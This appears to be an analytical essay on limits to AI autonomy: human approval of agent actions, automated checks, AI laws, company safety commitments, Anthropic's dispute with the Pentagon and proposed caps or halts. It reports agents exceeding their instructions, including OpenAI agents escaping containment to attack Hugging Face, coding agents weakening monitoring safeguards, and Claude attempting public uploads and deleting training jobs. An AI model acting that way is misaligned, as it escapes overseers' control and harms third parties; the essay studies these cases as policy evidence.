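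The testers had no project of their own to protect, which probably made them less careful than an engineer working on a company's live database. People did better in another experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where participants who reviewed an agent's prompts approved 40% of those in which it was overreaching. In the first randomised group of 94 people, those who instead wrote their own policies in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed prompts. Human review can evidently work much better than it did with Anthropic's testers, but it still let through a large share of the overreach.

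On 14 August, about six months after publishing its study of autonomy, Anthropic replaced human approval with the automated check as the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its other apps on these plans.

Anthropic gives safety as one reason. Among sessions its systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment. The commercial reason is easier to see. At business customers that adopted auto mode, the people who used it submitted about 25% more finished pieces of code, although keen users may have been more productive anyway.

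### What employers and their developers allow

Large customers could keep the old default for longer, and their administrators can turn auto mode off. Anthropic does not say how many have, but it describes some customers that welcomed the change. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks altogether, and Garner Health made it the default for all 550 employees. Anthropic chose to advertise these customers, so they show that some firms will stop requiring approval for each action, but not how many.

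*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, surveyed 203 developers in August and September. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than others, perhaps because they used agents more heavily.

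How much autonomy people granted varied more between developers than between activities. That is worrying for an employer that relies on its staff to apply a cap, and it fits the wartime evidence that rules hold less well when individuals can break them. An earlier survey of 448 Microsoft developers, which Wu and colleagues cite, found that people would accept less AI autonomy in work they were responsible for. Command responsibility gives officers a similar motive.

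The new survey's sample is not representative. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn and a paid survey site, and discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because respondents had finished suspiciously fast.

### What OpenAI's task figures measure

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, tracks how often agents finish the jobs its own researchers give them. In October, agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate also varied by type of work, at 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

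The figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. OpenAI cautions that some of the rise could be due to researchers getting better at choosing suitable tasks. A task could also count as successful if the agent needed help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, said in September that people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

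An agent can finish four hours of work alone and still need an engineer's permission before anyone uses the result, so none of this measures an agent's authority to make decisions. In September OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and decided which results to pursue and whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up very little of what its agents wrote.

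Anthropic's own measure has a similar limit. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad instruction, under human supervision. In one example, Claude found and repaired a fault in a software pipeline, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

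### After agents exceeded their instructions

Both companies have disclosed cases in which agents took actions nobody had asked for. The most serious came in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging more than 80 escapes from containment (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack foreseeable and blames OpenAI for testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

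OpenAI tightened its controls. On 20 July it shut down part of its training infrastructure, then restored it with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It has since described wider monitoring and limits on internet access. In October it disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour.

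These measures limited what agents could reach and set how closely OpenAI watched them. As OpenAI describes them, they did not require a person to approve each action. The two-week pause was a partial capability halt, and what followed shows how easily work can move around a narrow limit. In the week after OpenAI put extra security restrictions on its Astra model in August, the computing power it used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but work on other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed.

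Anthropic responded to smaller incidents by relying more on its automated check. In one case, Claude tried to put a report on a public site after failing to upload it to an internal drive. In another, it tried to delete training jobs running on hundreds of chips. The check stopped both attempts, and Anthropic cited the incidents in arguing for auto mode.

### Erosion, or supervision in a different place

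Users turned off prompts when they could, their output rose, and Anthropic then changed the default, as economic models of the cost of human approval would predict. Convenience alone might seem to explain why the caps weakened.

But people may have stopped checking individual commands because they found better points at which to check an agent's work. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans it shows them. Engineers at Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro let agents work and then review the finished code. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, more than half of the answers were requests for agents whose actions were bounded, observable or reversible, so these developers were not just asking for fewer interruptions.

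The disagreement depends on whether later checks catch what earlier ones would have caught. Later checks may catch faults in the code, although reviewers in the experiments described earlier missed hidden defects in agents' code. They are less likely to catch harmful actions in time, because an agent can delete data or read a password before an engineer reviews its code, and without leaving any trace in that code. A user who rejects a plan isn't always making a safety check, since they may just have wanted something else.

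Another machine, rather than a person, now does most of the checking for harmful actions, as happened in share trading. If Anthropic's figures are roughly right, this is safer than having a tired person click "approve", but it limits autonomy less than human approval does.

The old prompts were also a default that any user could change, so their decline is weak evidence about a rule that an employer enforces by withholding passwords from its agents. Approval has lasted better for releasing an agent's work, such as putting new code into a live system. Anthropic still advises people to review important changes of this kind themselves.

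The amount of work waiting at that point is growing quickly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found that more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. About a quarter of sampled individual users had delegated at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). At OpenAI, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day in October. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day checking the agents' work would have about ten minutes for each hour that an agent had run.

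## AI laws and company commitments: which kind of limit has been adopted

Legislators have been more willing to limit machines' decisions than their capabilities. Most limits on capability have come from promises by companies, which have also restricted who may use their models.

### Laws that keep a person in the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. The regulation has applied since 2018, and an EU directive of 1995 contained an earlier version of the rule. The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human review. A bank may therefore refuse loans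 automatically and employ reviewers only for customers who complain, which takes far fewer people than having someone approve every decision.

The leading case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had turned down an applicant because of a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that the law would have a gap if SCHUFA could shift responsibility to the lender, which often did not know how the score was calculated. An Amsterdam appeals court had taken a similar view that April in a case against Uber, which said that its staff had reviewed software findings of fraud before it dismissed drivers. The court called the staff's part "not much more than a purely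 symbolic act". Both courts examined whether human control was effective or only nominal, which most of the treaties and contracts in this history did not provide for.

Governments have nevertheless begun to loosen the rule. Britain, which kept the EU rule after leaving the bloc, passed a law in 2025 that lets companies automate most such decisions as long as people can challenge them. That November, the European Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use.

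Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, assess credit or help the police. Developers must build these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. In most cases this means a human on the loop, who can intervene but doesn't have to approve each decision. The article requires approval only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, similar to the two-officer rule for launching missiles. Police and border agencies can get an exemption.

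None of this applies yet. The duty was meant to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed it after the technical standards ran late and companies complained about the burden. It will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts.

Several American states have set stricter limits on AI autonomy in health insurance. Since January 2025, only a doctor or another licensed professional in California may refuse, delay or reduce care as not medically necessary. Texas followed that September by barring automated systems from making such refusals, even in part. Arizona now requires a doctor to review each refusal individually and exercise independent judgement.

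These laws let software approve claims and require a person only for refusals, the decisions insurers have most to gain from automating. By that measure, they are better precedents than most civilian rules. But California's law, which requires a licensed reviewer, sets no minimum review time, and the Cigna doctors who rejected claims in seconds were also licensed. State insurance law also does not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, and those employers cover about two-thirds of Americans with insurance through work. The laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record.

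On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed international AI rules, called the "Manchester Compact", for the G20 group of large economies to agree in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check developers' work, and the public should have reason to be confident that AI does good.

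Only the first guardrail limits what AI may do by itself, and it does not require anyone's approval beforehand. Developers may not yet be able to meet it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham spoke of a dangerous tipping point at which AI improves itself, but he asked for control rather than a halt. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that no other government has signed up yet and that Britain is putting the agreement ahead of its own binding law.

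### Promises to stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. No leading developer stopped, and one of the signatories, Elon Musk, announced a new AI company that July. In October 2025 the institute went further, publishing a statement that called for the conditional ban on superintelligence it later polled voters about. Over 100,000 people signed the statement. Neither text is binding, and few of the signatories could have built the systems they wanted to stop, so the texts show concern about AI more than they show restraint in developing it.

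Anthropic did have that ability when it adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 under the policy because it could not rule out that the model had reached one of the levels.

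On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise to pause. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Anthropic (2026) presented the change as keeping what had worked and adding transparency. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on published risk reports, outside reviewers and a safety roadmap. It still provides for a delay, but only if Anthropic believes both that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

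People disagree about how firm the old promise was. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast", like Ulysses passing the Sirens. The company's defenders called it a framework that they had always expected to revise. Outsiders could not enforce it. By July, the policy had reached version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026).

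OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "Critical" level for hacking ability, which calls for safeguards even while a model is in development. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have reached that level. The company's figures on reinforcement learning show that it slowed some of its work, and it added monitoring that uses about 20% more computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also began to rewrite the framework. The rewrite could make the rules stricter, so it does not prove that OpenAI is weakening its commitment. But a developer that sets its own threshold can also move it, and has the most reason to do so when a valuable model is about to cross it.

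On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings about the technology (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). If the groups won the case, which is only a few weeks old, the result would be the first binding halt on AI capability in the United States.

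Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October, would also involve the courts, letting the government block a model only if it showed a judge that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates thought this weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to revise another part, which would override some state laws (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A judge can be a useful check on a government that wants to punish a company, but the government would have to prove that a disaster was close using evidence that the developer mostly holds, and the difficulty of measuring new models would make this harder.

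### Restricting who can use a model

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged the model too good at hacking for general release. It finished the model, then offered it only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Within weeks, Bloomberg reported that a few unauthorised people had gained access to the model through a contractor's systems.

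The restriction kept that level of ability off the market for only two months, though that is long enough to repair many flaws. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. By November it was selling one model under two names, with strong safeguards for most customers and fewer for approved cybersecurity and biomedical researchers. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, put Mythos' ability to exploit flaws about seven months ahead of the trend, so Anthropic gave up sales during part of a real lead.

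Anthropic announced a broader restriction on 30 November. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up with development. Anyone can see whether a company has released a model, so this promise is easier to check than one about training. The pause also costs Anthropic revenue soon after it sold shares to the public. But a developer that pauses releases can still use its best models for its own research, where people most fear a rapid acceleration.

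### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Also in 2026, a government put severe pressure on a company over its limit on AI autonomy. American defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 on terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The limit existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see how the Pentagon was using the model, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

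In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth also said other vendors had never raised such concerns.

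In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but argued that current AI was too unreliable to power them, and offered to help improve it. The cap was therefore provisional, because a better model might have removed the reason for it. Anthropic later added that it had never sought a say in particular operations.

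On 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts and confirmed the designation in March. Among the alternative suppliers, Musk's company xAI had already signed and Google was close to a deal, Common Dreams reported. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Trump's order. It said its contract also restricted autonomous weapons, but the wording it published applied only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control, and Hegseth can rewrite the policy.

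The courts have split over the government's treatment of Anthropic. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The judge noted that officials had kept negotiating with a company they considered a security threat, and that Anthropic had no hidden access that would let it sabotage its model. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted Hegseth's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

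On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even a complete victory would not oblige the Pentagon to accept the cap. The district judge who ruled for Anthropic also said the department may buy from whichever company it likes.

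This is one of the clearest cases of costly restraint on record. Anthropic knew about the threat, could have avoided it by signing, and says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The company could survive that loss. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that investors valued it at $1.3 trillion when it listed its shares in November. The restraint achieved much less as a limit on weapons. Anthropic kept to its cap, but the Pentagon found other suppliers, so the cap did not bind the armed forces.

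Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on the same day that Amodei met Hegseth, and two days later, under the same managers, it refused to drop its cap on autonomous weapons. This supports the view that autonomy caps are firmer than capability halts, but the money at stake may explain the difference just as well. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, while Anthropic's sales were then running at about $14 billion a year. A long pause in development would have threatened nearly all of those sales.

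### Which limits bind

| Document | What it limits | Does it bind? | Has anything tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions | Yes, with large fines | Yes, in several courts |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Decisions | From December 2027 | No |
| State laws on health insurance | Decisions | Yes, for plans that states regulate | Hardly |
| Manchester Compact | Decisions, loosely | No | No |
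| Open letters of 2023 and 2025 | Capability | No | Developers ignored the first |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Capability | Only by its own choice | Withdrawn under competition |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | Capability | Only by its own choice | Yes; under revision |
| Public Citizen's lawsuit | Capability | Only if it succeeds | Pending |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Capability, through a court | No | No |
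| Mythos Preview restrictions | Access | Only by Anthropic's choice | Wider release after two months |
| Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon | Decisions | By contract | Yes; Anthropic kept them and lost the customer |

Every law in force in the table limits AI decisions. Legislators who have dealt with capability have mostly asked for information. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations but doesn't limit the size of their models. This fits the claim that caps on autonomy are easier to adopt. However, the binding caps cover loans, job applications and insurance claims, where adding a reviewer costs little. No legislature has yet capped AI autonomy in the work that AI companies most want to automate, such as programming and AI research, so these laws are weak evidence of how a cap would fare there.

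California may soon test a stronger kind of limit. Hashim and colleagues report that the state announced proposals in November for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories.

### Proposals that choose between the limits

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes restricting AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence. He argues that systems with only one or two of these properties are much easier to control. He would cap the computing power used to train and run AI, and enforce the cap partly through features built into chips. Developers who combined all three properties would face strict liability, meaning that they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Those who built more limited systems would get some protection from lawsuits.

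The liability rule would give a firm a commercial reason to keep a person in charge, which few autonomy caps do. The main objection is that computing power is an unreliable guide to ability. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, after three years a fixed cap would permit models as capable as those that once needed 27 times as much. Regulators could keep lowering the cap, but each reduction would affect more ordinary uses. The liability rule also has a gap, because a developer could sell an agent that asks for approval by default and let customers turn the requests off. A court would then have to decide who had made the agent autonomous.

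*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* proposes a limit only on autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues describe five levels. The lowest is a model whose output doesn't affect what a program does next, and the highest is an agent that writes and runs new code. They oppose developing agents at the highest level because errors build up over many steps and an agent that can run any code could override human control.

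The main objection is that developers exceeded this limit almost immediately. Coding agents routinely write and run new code, and many firms now depend on them. In places, the paper defines full autonomy more narrowly, as running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent confined to a sandbox. Under that definition, the proposal mostly limits access, and its strength depends on the sandbox.

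Supporters of a treaty to halt superintelligence think both kinds of cap come too late. A rule requiring approval works only if the system cannot deceive or bypass the person who gives it, and a system much more intelligent than people might do either. The OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring did something similar on a small scale. The draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would therefore forbid training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers think GPT-4 took, and require inspections of large groups of chips.

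This argument is hard to rebut if its premise is true, since no precedent for human control involves a machine that could outwit its supervisor. The main objection is political, because the treaty would require the United States and China to give up a technology both regard as essential. Enforcing it against a country that refused to join could mean sanctions or even attacks on data centres.

A newer proposal falls between a cap and a halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI trains more powerful successors by itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, examines each principle and notes that OpenAI also wants to slow the pace. If legislators wrote the limit as a rule that people must direct AI research, it would be an autonomy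 cap that also slowed capability growth. Checking compliance would require someone inside the laboratory, and Amodei also proposes giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. A company might accept such evaluators from its own government, but rival states would face the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspections can reveal too much.
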